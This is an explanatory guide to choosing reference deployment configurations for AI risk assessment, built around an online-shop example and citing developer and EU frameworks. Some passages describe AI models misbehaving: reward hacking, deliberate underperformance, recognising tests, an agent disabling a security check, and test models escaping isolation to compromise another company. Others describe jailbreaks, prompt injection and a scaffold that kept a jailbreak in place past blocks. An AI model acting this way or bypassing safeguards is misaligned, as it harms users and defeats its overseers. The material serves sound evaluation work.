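# Choosing a reference deployment configuration for AI risk assessment

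## What a deployment configuration is and why risk figures depend on it

A deployment configuration is everything around an AI model that shapes what the model does: its standing instructions, the software that runs it, its tools and permissions, its computing budget, its safeguards and its users. The model alone is a large file of numbers used to turn an input into an output. It does nothing until someone puts it inside a configuration, whether for a laboratory test or a product.

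Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run such tests to estimate risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The estimate depends on the configuration. For example, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that a string of text that is harmless in a sealed-off chatbot can be dangerous in an agent (a model that acts over many steps through software tools) with permission to write to a database. An assessor therefore has to choose a reference configuration, which is the one they measure risk in and compare the others against.

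### One model, built up in steps

Suppose a company with an online shop starts using a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. At first, an employee types a question and reads the answer. The model can then cause harm only through someone who reads its answers. That person might believe a wrong answer, or someone with bad intentions might learn how to exploit a flaw in the shop's software and then carry out the attack by hand.

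The company next writes a system prompt, a standing text that precedes every user's message and describes the model's job. If the prompt contains a password or customer data, a user may get the model to repeat it. Loose wording is also a risk. *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, which examines AI agents in small and medium-sized firms, reports that the choice of model mattered far less in its 2026 data than a configuration decision the firm had probably never consciously made. A shop owner may use one sentence to describe a job that a vendor's evaluation would specify precisely.

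The next component is the scaffold, the software that runs a model in a loop and manages its prompts, memory, tools and retries. Many sources call it a "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the software receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model chose, feeds the result back to it and repeats. This loop lets the model complete long tasks that would not fit in a single answer, including harmful ones, and an early mistake can affect every later step. A test of an agent always tests the scaffold and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

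The tool set is the list of actions a model can take outside its own text, such as running code or browsing. With tools, a model can cause harm without anyone reading its output. For example, a customer service model with a refund tool can wrongly issue a refund, while a model without one can only promise it. Tools that fetch outside material also expose the model to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, the scaffold passes that text to the model, and the model follows the instructions. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, yields only forbidden text in a chatbot, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that in a connected agent it can become a command to read, write, send or execute.

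Permissions determine what those tools can reach and whether a person must approve each action. The same code-running tool might work in an isolated test environment or on the shop's live server. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a coding assistant that only suggests code is less exposed to injected terminal commands than a more autonomous one. Permissions can also determine which harms are possible. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) lists 41 risks for systems that look up documents before answering, and uses six properties of the deployment to identify which apply. An isolated system, for instance, has no network-based risks.

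A model's risk depends on its actual access, which may differ from its documented access. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Carter Musheno recounts the case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

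The budget is the tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), attempts, time and money allowed for a task. A larger budget makes rare events likely. If a model breaks into a server with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 2% and k at 100, that is about 87%. The same sum covers accidents: an honest shop assistant that wrongly deletes a record in 2% of its tasks has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred. (Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that fails for want of some piece of knowledge will tend to fail again, and an attacker whose failures set off an alarm does not get a hundred tries.)

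Last, the company adds safeguards to prevent harm, namely refusal training, filters, monitors and access limits. These lower the risk from everything above but also introduce new failures. A filter may block honest customers, or let an attacker through while the company relies on it. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to bypass safety training. Refusals also hide what a model could do, so a developer can measure this by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals.

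A deployment configuration also includes its users. In Musheno's CSIS primer, each actor starts with some of the expertise, money, materials and access they need, and AI supplies some of what is missing. The same model therefore poses very different risks depending on whether a novice, a trained expert or a state programme uses it. One study he cites found that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

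### Capability, propensity and residual risk

No single configuration suits every question about the shop's model. One question is whether the model could break into a server if an expert tried to make it do so. This question is about capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries to make it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompting, scaffolding, tools, budget or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A failed test is therefore weak evidence of incapacity unless the tester made a serious effort at elicitation.

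Propensity is how often a model does something harmful without anyone asking for it. For example, a model told only to fix a broken checkout page might switch off a security check that stands in its way. A model's capabilities don't determine its propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion. A model can also obediently help a criminal without any harmful tendency of its own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore calls for tests of dangerous capabilities and tests of the propensity to use them, which help assess how likely the harm is.

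Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards working as deployed. The term comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in that field a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. *R-BED* (2026) defines residual risk for a specified configuration and credits only tested controls. If there is too little evidence to set an upper bound, the assessor must record an abstention so that readers don't mistake a missing estimate for zero risk.

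### Risk as a function of the configuration

Hold the model fixed and write c for the configuration. Risk is then a function r(c):

r(c) = Σ P(h | c) × S(h | c)

The sum runs over the harms h under study, P is the probability that a harm occurs in some fixed period, and S is its expected severity if it does. For misuse, *R-BED* splits the product into the probability that someone attempts it, the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls, and the expected severity of a success. Every factor depends on c. A better scaffold raises the chance of success, wider permissions raise the severity, and the number of attempts depends on how open and well guarded the system is.

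On this account, "the risk of the model" is undefined until someone specifies the configuration c. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates this with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to lure people to a malicious page. The email itself is ordinary and the malicious content is on a web page that the model never sees, so nothing in the request distinguishes a marketer from a thief. The paper allows a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. For these harms, r(c) is high in any configuration that lets the model produce them.

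A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself. This is true and consistent with the notation. Retraining a model can lower r(c) across many configurations at once, but it does not give the model a risk figure of its own.

How much r varies has to be measured, and it may vary little in some cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffold effects explained only 0.5% of the variance in its results, although one scaffold lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

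Since people run one model in many configurations, an assessor who wants a single number must also choose a summary. Let w(c) be the share of use that falls to configuration c. Three summaries are in common reach:

- the risk in the most common configuration, r(c) for the c with the largest w(c);
- the average weighted by use, Σ w(c) r(c);
- the maximum of r(c) over some set of configurations.

The average risk across configurations can be far below the maximum when a rarely used configuration accounts for most of the danger. A developer needs usage data to calculate the average, and may not have it before release. Finding the maximum requires a limit on which configurations are included, because otherwise it is always possible to imagine a worse one.

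A typical configuration represents how the system is ordinarily used. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) builds tests of typical use from a representative sample of real conversations to estimate how often a new model would misbehave once deployed. The worst credible configuration is the one with the highest risk that a stated actor or deployer could realistically set up within a stated budget. Stating the actor and budget limits which configurations count. For claims about capability, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar configuration, the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use. Either the typical or the worst credible configuration can serve as the reference.

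### Two opposite errors

Testing a model in a setup that is too weak understates the danger. According to OpenAI, a scaffold that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler scaffold. A tester with the simpler scaffold records a failure, and a reader takes it for incapacity. The developer then releases the model with too few safeguards, and attackers may be the first to discover the better scaffold. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can recall them.

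Testing a model in a setup that no one will ever use overstates the danger. A test team with a month, unlimited computing and expert help at every step may get a model to do something that no actual attacker would find worth the trouble. OpenAI acknowledges that safeguard tests with too large a budget can overstate how likely or how severe a problem is. Overstating risk leads to delayed releases, missing features and refusals that affect honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows how broad those refusals can become, since a model that refuses to write any phishing email has to refuse to write emails at all. False alarms also take attention away from real risks.

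Overstating risk does some damage every day, but a better test can correct it, whereas understating risk may do no damage for months and then a great deal at once. This difference is a reason to lean towards stronger setups where the harm would be severe and irreversible, but a poor one for an assistant whose worst mistake is giving a wrong delivery date.

A sound test can also overstate or understate risk if someone misreads what it measures. Testing a helpful-only model with a large budget is a good way to measure capability, and the result overstates the danger only when someone treats it as residual risk. Testing the finished product with every filter on may give a fair estimate of residual risk for ordinary customers, but the result understates the danger if someone treats it as a measure of capability, because filters can fail.

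Putting more effort into a propensity test does not reliably reveal more harmful behaviour. An elaborate artificial scenario may trigger evaluation awareness, meaning the model recognises that it is being tested. This may change its behaviour and make the result look better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

### Where the comparison with engineering fails

Engineers deal with the same dependence by stating the conditions under which a safety claim holds. A lift, for example, has a plate showing its maximum load, and the maker assures its safety only up to that load. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. It notes that safety work on the most capable general-purpose models typically looks at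 dangers beyond any specific application.

Nobody can fully specify the conditions in which a general-purpose AI model will be used, because it is deployed in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers cannot anticipate and test every use. The conditions also change after testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) stresses that new uses emerge once a system is public, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for continued reassessment because a deployment may acquire tools or responsibilities that it lacked when it was evaluated. Misuse makes the conditions even harder to specify, because an attacker chooses the configuration for the harm it allows.

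## Deciding what the assessment must show and which rules apply

No single configuration suits every question, so an assessor has to write down a claim before choosing a configuration to fit it. The online shop, for instance, might want to know whether a newer model would do less damage than the current one, or how many wrong refunds its assistant will issue in a month.

A usable claim specifies the system, the outcome, the user, the user's budget and the safeguards in force. If one is missing, whoever builds the test will choose it without noticing, probably by using whichever scaffold they already have installed.

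### Five claims and the setups they need

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, dated 29 May 2026, separates three kinds of claim and matches each to a setup. The first three rows of this table list these pairs. The last two rows add claims that the playbook does not cover but an assessor often needs.

| Claim | Setup it needs | Evidence to give with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can complete a certain type of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
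| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand a certain attack | The strongest credible attack by a stated adversary | The safeguards in force, the method of attack and its budget |
| Propensity: how often the system does harm that nobody asked for | Realistic tasks with the planned scaffold, tools and permissions, and no request for the harm | The rate, and any signs that the model recognised the test |
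| Residual risk in ordinary use: how much harm remains once the product is running | The finished product with its safeguards on, and a representative mix of users and tasks | The rate and severity of harm, and the users and period they refer to |

OpenAI frames its capability claim as the claim that the system can do the task, which one genuine success in a credible setup proves. Safety decisions mostly depend on showing that the system cannot do the task, and no number of failures proves that outright. Failures mean little unless evaluators have made a serious effort to elicit the capability, so OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure.

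A low success rate also does not prove that the risk is low. OpenAI suggests considering the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. If an attempt costs $5 and 2% of attempts succeed, each success costs $250 on average, which many criminals could afford.

A controlled comparison takes less effort per system but more discipline. The tester must not improve the scaffold for one model halfway through, because readers then couldn't tell whether a higher score came from the model or the scaffold. A shared scaffold can still favour one model by accident, which is why OpenAI also allows a fixed set of scaffolds. If each system gets its own optimised setup, the report should say that it compares whole systems rather than models.

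In a safeguards test, the scaffold can be part of the attack. The playbook describes a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack pattern that works across many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, to build a scaffold that inserted the pattern into the conversation, kept it in place across turns and after blocks, and reused it for every malicious request OpenAI supplied. A tester who only typed prompts by hand could have supported only a much narrower claim, about resistance to simple prompting.

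OpenAI is advising people who test its own models. It also gives them guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test capabilities. This is sensible because customers are likely to use the same interface, but a developer that provides the model, the advice and the default scaffold has considerable influence over the result. The developer's interests conflict, since strong elicitation makes a model look both more useful and more dangerous. An outside evaluator can accept the three categories on their merits and still keep at least one setup that the developer didn't help choose.

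### The two missing claims

The playbook sets propensity aside in a footnote, where OpenAI says that more work is needed on how the choice of scaffold affects propensity tests, and that a scaffold which supports longer tasks may also change which unintended behaviours appear. More experiments alone would not resolve the difficulty, because "strongest credible setup" has no clear meaning for a claim about propensity. If the tester urges the shop's assistant to switch off a security check and it does, the test has measured obedience rather than propensity. The test needs to give the assistant an opportunity to switch off the check, and perhaps a reason to, but leave the decision to the assistant.

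A safeguard test measures how likely an attack is to succeed once someone attempts it. Residual risk in ordinary use also depends on how often people attempt attacks and how often accidents happen, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose that attacks on the shop's assistant succeed 10% of the time, and that one conversation in 100,000 is an attack. That is one successful attack per million conversations. If the assistant also wrongly deletes an order in one honest conversation out of 10,000, there will be about a hundred accidents for every successful attack. Whether the accidents matter more than the attacks depends on how severe each is.

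### Which claim the decision rests on

A developer whose model is far too weak to do serious harm can rely on the capability claim alone. Safeguards and propensity barely matter to that argument. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for tracking severe risks, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Its evaluations suggested that, even without safeguards, the models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity.

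That argument gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

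Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the same shift in general terms. A case that AI systems will not carry out sabotage may at first rely heavily on evidence that they are unable to. As that becomes harder to show, the case will probably need some combination of restrictions on the models inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Each of these arguments needs its own test configuration. An assessor should therefore work out which claim the release decision depends on and spend most of the testing effort there. For example, a month of safeguard testing adds little to an argument that the systems are incapable of sabotage.

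### A comparison mistaken for a ceiling

A common way to go wrong is to take a score from a controlled comparison and quote it as the most a model can do. The notation makes the mistake easy to see. Let s(A, e) be the success rate of model A in setup e, and let E be the set of all setups that a stated actor could afford. The two claims are then about different quantities:

- capability of A: the maximum of s(A, e) over all e in E;
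- comparison of A with B: s(A, e₀) − s(B, e₀), for one shared setup e₀.

Since e₀ is only one member of E, s(A, e₀) can't be higher than the maximum, and it may be much lower.

Suppose a developer tests two models, A and B, on a set of hacking tasks in a simple shared scaffold. A completes 30% of the tasks and B completes 40%. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete 50%, and someone cites these results in a release memo as evidence that both models fall below the threshold. A customer then builds a scaffold that keeps notes during long tasks, in which A completes 60% and B completes 45%. The original test correctly showed that B outperformed A in the shared scaffold, but it didn't show that both models fall below the threshold or that B is the more capable model.

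The time-horizon measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, are an example of a good comparison, though a reader could easily misuse them. METR estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. It uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds for each batch of results. When METR added tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models in the new setup. OpenAI cites METR's measurements as an appropriate use of a fixed setup.

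If a model has a horizon of six hours, that figure refers to a chosen level of reliability, so the model will sometimes complete longer tasks. The figure also comes from shared scaffolds, and someone who builds one for a particular job may get more out of the model. A newspaper would therefore be wrong to report six hours as the longest job the model can do. OpenAI mentions an AISI test in which ten times the token budget improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling off at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that scaffold and budget.

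A score is a safe lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes behind it are genuine. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Which rules apply, and to whom

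Some assessors can choose their claims, while others must meet requirements set by someone else. The most detailed public requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

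The online shop is not one of them, because the chapter covers models and the shop has only built a system around someone else's. The shop's configuration may still appear in the model provider's assessment. Under Recital 2 of the chapter, providers should take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. The provider is therefore responsible for considering configurations that other people will build.

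Developers also write their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. One common element is capability thresholds, the levels at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. These policies therefore usually start from the capability claim and turn to safeguards once a model has, or may have, crossed a threshold.

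OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach to severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The table compares what these and the other texts require of a test setup.

| Document | What it covers | Demands on the tested setup | Treatment of weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Safety and Security chapter | The most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the relevant misuse actors and the expected context of use | A safety margin, with no figure |
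| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI models and agents that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold | The most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning where the expected access calls for it | Each result is a lower bound, and OpenAI reassesses as techniques change |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI models that fall under the California and EU rules | State-of-the-art evaluations based on its own risk scenarios | One-time results are lower bounds, and OpenAI adds safety margins |
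| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic's public models, and internal ones that pose significant extra risk | No highly specific evaluations named in advance; Anthropic recommends strong arguments for safety instead | Flexibility in how to evaluate each threshold |

Two of these documents have changed or are about to. Anthropic has updated its policy three times since version 3.0, most recently with version 3.3 on 26 May 2026. The changes Anthropic describes concern the definitions of two thresholds, outside review, the timing of updates and its freedom to pause development. They don't affect how to set up a test. OpenAI's change may be larger. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*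 (2026). An assessor who relies on version 2 of the framework should check whether a replacement has appeared.

### Thresholds that fix part of the configuration

A threshold's definition often determines part of the configuration. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic relevant training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This definition specifies both the user and the baseline, so a test with expert virologists, or one that gave the control group a recent AI model, would measure something else.

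The "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity specifies both tool access and the amount of human help. A model can reach it by using tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A test in a plain chat window can't show that a model falls short of this threshold, because the model has no tools there.

In its recommendations, Anthropic asks developers to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights. These two routes imply different setups for the same actor. Someone using the product has to get past its filters and monitoring, while a thief can run the model without them and can also fine-tune it. For theft, the capabilities that matter are those of the model without any of the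 product's protections, and security against theft keeps the risk down.

Anthropic wants developers of very advanced models to consider malicious insiders and to account for tools deployed internally with fewer restrictions than public products. A developer that tests only the public product may miss its riskiest configuration.

Some configuration changes are also reasons to test again under these rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to an existing model when the company starts allowing fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably fit. Under the EU chapter, providers schedule lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by user access, computing power at run time or what the model can access. These evaluations do not have to meet the detailed elicitation standards, which apply only to the full assessment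 before release and after certain later changes.

### Where the rules conflict or stay vague

The EU chapter sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Providers must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could draw out of the model, and must also at least match the context in which the providers expect it to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. For the shop's assistant, the first standard suggests testing a model that doesn't refuse, in a hacker's custom scaffold, and the second suggests testing with the refund tool and polite customers. No single configuration represents both, so running two tests is the safer reading. Testing only the hacker's configuration, the more dangerous of the two, would be simpler but could miss an accident that occurs only when the refund tool is connected.

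The chapter also applies the same elicitation standard to capabilities and propensities. Providers should reduce the risk of under-elicitation through methods such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering and better scaffolds. That makes sense for capabilities, where the aim is to find out what the model can be pushed into doing. But fine-tuning a model towards a behaviour and then counting how often it occurs would provide very little evidence about the original model's propensity. For propensities, it makes more sense to apply the chapter's other aim of reducing the risk that the model deceives its testers.

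The assumed user also differs between documents. OpenAI's playbook bases a capability test on what a capable user would reasonably use, whereas its Preparedness Framework refers to what an adversary could extract and the high end of what threat actors can be expected to do. The framework also calls for the best scaffolds then available. A novice with bad intentions may have no access to the best scaffold, and a well-funded criminal group may have built a better one privately. An assessor who must satisfy both documents should name the actor and explain any difference between that actor's scaffold and the one in the test.

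Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, lists proper elicitation and consistent testing protocols across models among the requirements for a valid assessment. Both are reasonable, but they can conflict because the best scaffold for one model may be a poor one for another. Distinguishing the five claims reduces this problem, since consistency matters most for a comparison and strong elicitation matters most for a capability claim. A developer who needs to make both claims can test all the models with a shared setup first, then improve the scaffold for each model separately.

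The conflict can matter for regulation. Under the EU chapter, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, and may then skip independent outside evaluation of the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The benchmark condition is a controlled comparison so, as described earlier, two models may score the same in a plain scaffold even though the newer one gains far more from a good one. The chapter asks for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, but repeating the comparison in a strong scaffold would address the problem more directly.

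The documents also differ on which harms count. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A result could be relevant under one OpenAI document but not the other. Neither definition would cover a shop's AI assistant that issues wrong refunds, so the shop would have to set its own standard for ordinary use.

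### How much elicitation is enough

All of the documents are vague on this question. The EU chapter uses the term "state-of-the-art", which will mean something different next year. Its most concrete guidance is that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. This helps protect evaluators from being given far too little time, but it measures working time rather than what the team achieves. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report their result as a lower bound if they have pushed as far as is feasible and still see improvement. This covers how to describe the result but not when to stop. OpenAI calls building strong scaffolds and elicitation methods an open area of research.

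The lower bound creates a logical problem for anyone who wants to show that a model is below a threshold. Let m be the measured score, C the best score that the stated actor could achieve, and T the threshold. If the successes are genuine, m is no higher than C, apart from sampling error. The developer wants to show that C is below T, and a low m doesn't show that without some limit on the gap between them. If g is the largest plausible gap, the developer has to show that

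m + g < T.

A safety margin serves this purpose. The EU chapter requires providers to include one and to account for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and possible safeguard failures. It does not specify how large g should be or how to estimate it.

A disclosure by Anthropic in October 2024 illustrates why the distinction matters. The company said some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which the tester samples several answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. It said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team was more precise in a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The team member wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the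 models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

Anthropic's statement was about the size of the gap, while its employee's comment was about whether m + g stayed below T, which is what the release decision depends on. If a model scores 10% against a threshold of 50%, the testers would have to miss 40 percentage points for the conclusion to be wrong. At a score of 45%, missing 5 points would be enough. But Anthropic's statement would have misled a reader who used the published scores for another purpose, such as forecasting, even though the release decision was sound.

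Anthropic also admitted at the time that it could not reliably quantify its margin. Its earlier policy had mentioned a sixfold buffer for further scaling of models, but in one domain it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish that buffer. It said that existing techniques could not make such predictions with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but none of the current documents in the table gives a better formula.

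The distance to the threshold is still the most useful guide to how much work is needed. When the first scores are far below it, a moderate effort may be enough. When they are close, the assessor should continue until the test has used at least the full budget of the actor named in the claim. A score that is still rising at that point matters less than it seems to, because the claim concerns what that actor could achieve. The rise matters a great deal, however, if the actor's budget is likely to grow or prices are falling. In that case, the assessor should extend the test budget or shorten the period the claim covers. A score that levels off early is weaker reassurance, because a different scaffold might make it rise again.

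A model that deliberately underperforms would make the gap even harder to estimate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a reasonable default for severe harms. It also means that a developer with poor elicitation must either do more testing or add safeguards that the model may not need.

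## Describing how the system is used in practice

A claim about ordinary use needs a test setup that resembles ordinary use, but people often guess wrongly about what ordinary use looks like. A developer may picture someone typing questions into a chat window when most of the model's actions come from agents that edit files and databases. Instead of guessing, an assessor can list the products through which people reach the model, record how each one works, estimate how much each is used, merge those that hardly differ, and test a small set that represents them all.

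### Listing products and recording their settings

The list should include every route to the model, such as chat apps, coding tools, browser agents, scheduled jobs, the developer's internal tools and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for the details to record. It documents 30 prominent agents under 45 headings each, including the model, tools, memory, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops.

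One product may need several entries because its autonomy can vary with how it is used. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. A chat product can run at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at levels 3 to 5 in "deep research" mode. On business platforms, staff design an agent step by step, but the finished agent may start work whenever an email arrives, with no person involved.

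The entry for human approval should give the settings people use as well as the default. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run without it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action unless they change the setting. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. A tester who keeps the default would miss much of what experienced users do.

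An assessor who has the scaffold's code can check some of these entries directly. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores scaffold code for impact and human oversight without running the agent.

For the online shop, a finished inventory might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Configuration | Tools and permissions | Human approval | Share of sessions | Share of actions |
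|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | Searches the product catalogue | None | 90% | 15% |
| Refund assistant | Reads orders and issues refunds | Staff approve refunds above $50 | 8% | 10% |
| Nightly stock agent | Edits the stock database | None | 1% | 25% |
| Coding agent | Edits the website's code and runs commands | The programmer auto-approves in half of sessions | 1% | 50% |

### Estimating shares of use

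The shop's most common configuration is the website chat if it counts sessions, and the coding agent if it counts actions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same split in real data on ChatGPT and Codex use. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet it produced 16.5% of that group's output tokens. Among users in organisations, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

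Averaging each engineer's share of use also gives a different result from pooling everyone's tokens. The average engineer in an organisation generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but when Johnston and colleagues pooled all the engineers' tokens, Codex's share was 88.3%. The pooled share was higher because the people who use Codex generate far more tokens than those who don't.

The best unit for measuring use depends on how the harm occurs. If an agent could delete a record at any step, the assessor should count actions. Bad medical advice harms the person who relies on it, so conversations or users are better units for that risk. Tokens mostly measure computation and are a rough substitute for the other units.

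Two figures for the same habit can also differ because people define it differently. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* puts the share of Codex users who run more than one task at once at about 50%. Johnston and colleagues counted work in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and found that only about a third of individual and organisational users did this during a week in June 2026. An assessor who uses such a figure should include its definition.

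The shop can get its shares from its own logs, but an outside evaluator usually has to ask the developer or rely on published figures.

### Grouping configurations and choosing a set

Two configurations belong in one group if swapping one for the other would barely change the risk. Nobody knows this before testing, so the first grouping has to use features that plausibly affect it, such as what the tools can access, whether anyone approves actions, whether the model receives text from strangers, and how long it works on its own. The shop could therefore put its English and French chat windows in one group, unless it suspects that the safeguards work less well in French.

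Grouping usage by topic or model alone would hide differences between products. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) rated from 1 to 5 how much users left to Claude's judgement. For 26 of 31 types of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt. The rating gap averaged 0.37 points across all outputs, and about two thirds of it came from people leaving more to Claude on the same kind of task. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models. The difference is modest for a five-point scale, and a model assigned the scores, but it suggests sorting usage by product first and then by task.

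The test also has to combine features as they occur together in real use. In Anthropic's agent study, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. If a tester draws the task and the approval setting separately at random, the test will contain too many hard tasks under close supervision. Settings can't be averaged into a single run either. The shop's programmer auto-approves in half of sessions, so the shop needs runs both with and without auto-approval.

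The assessor can build the final set from the groups that account for most of the use, plus any group that could cause a different kind of harm. The shop would have five setups: the website chat, the refund assistant, the stock agent, and the coding agent with and without auto-approval. Some runs should also be long, because a test made only of short tasks would miss the mistakes that build up over a long run. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

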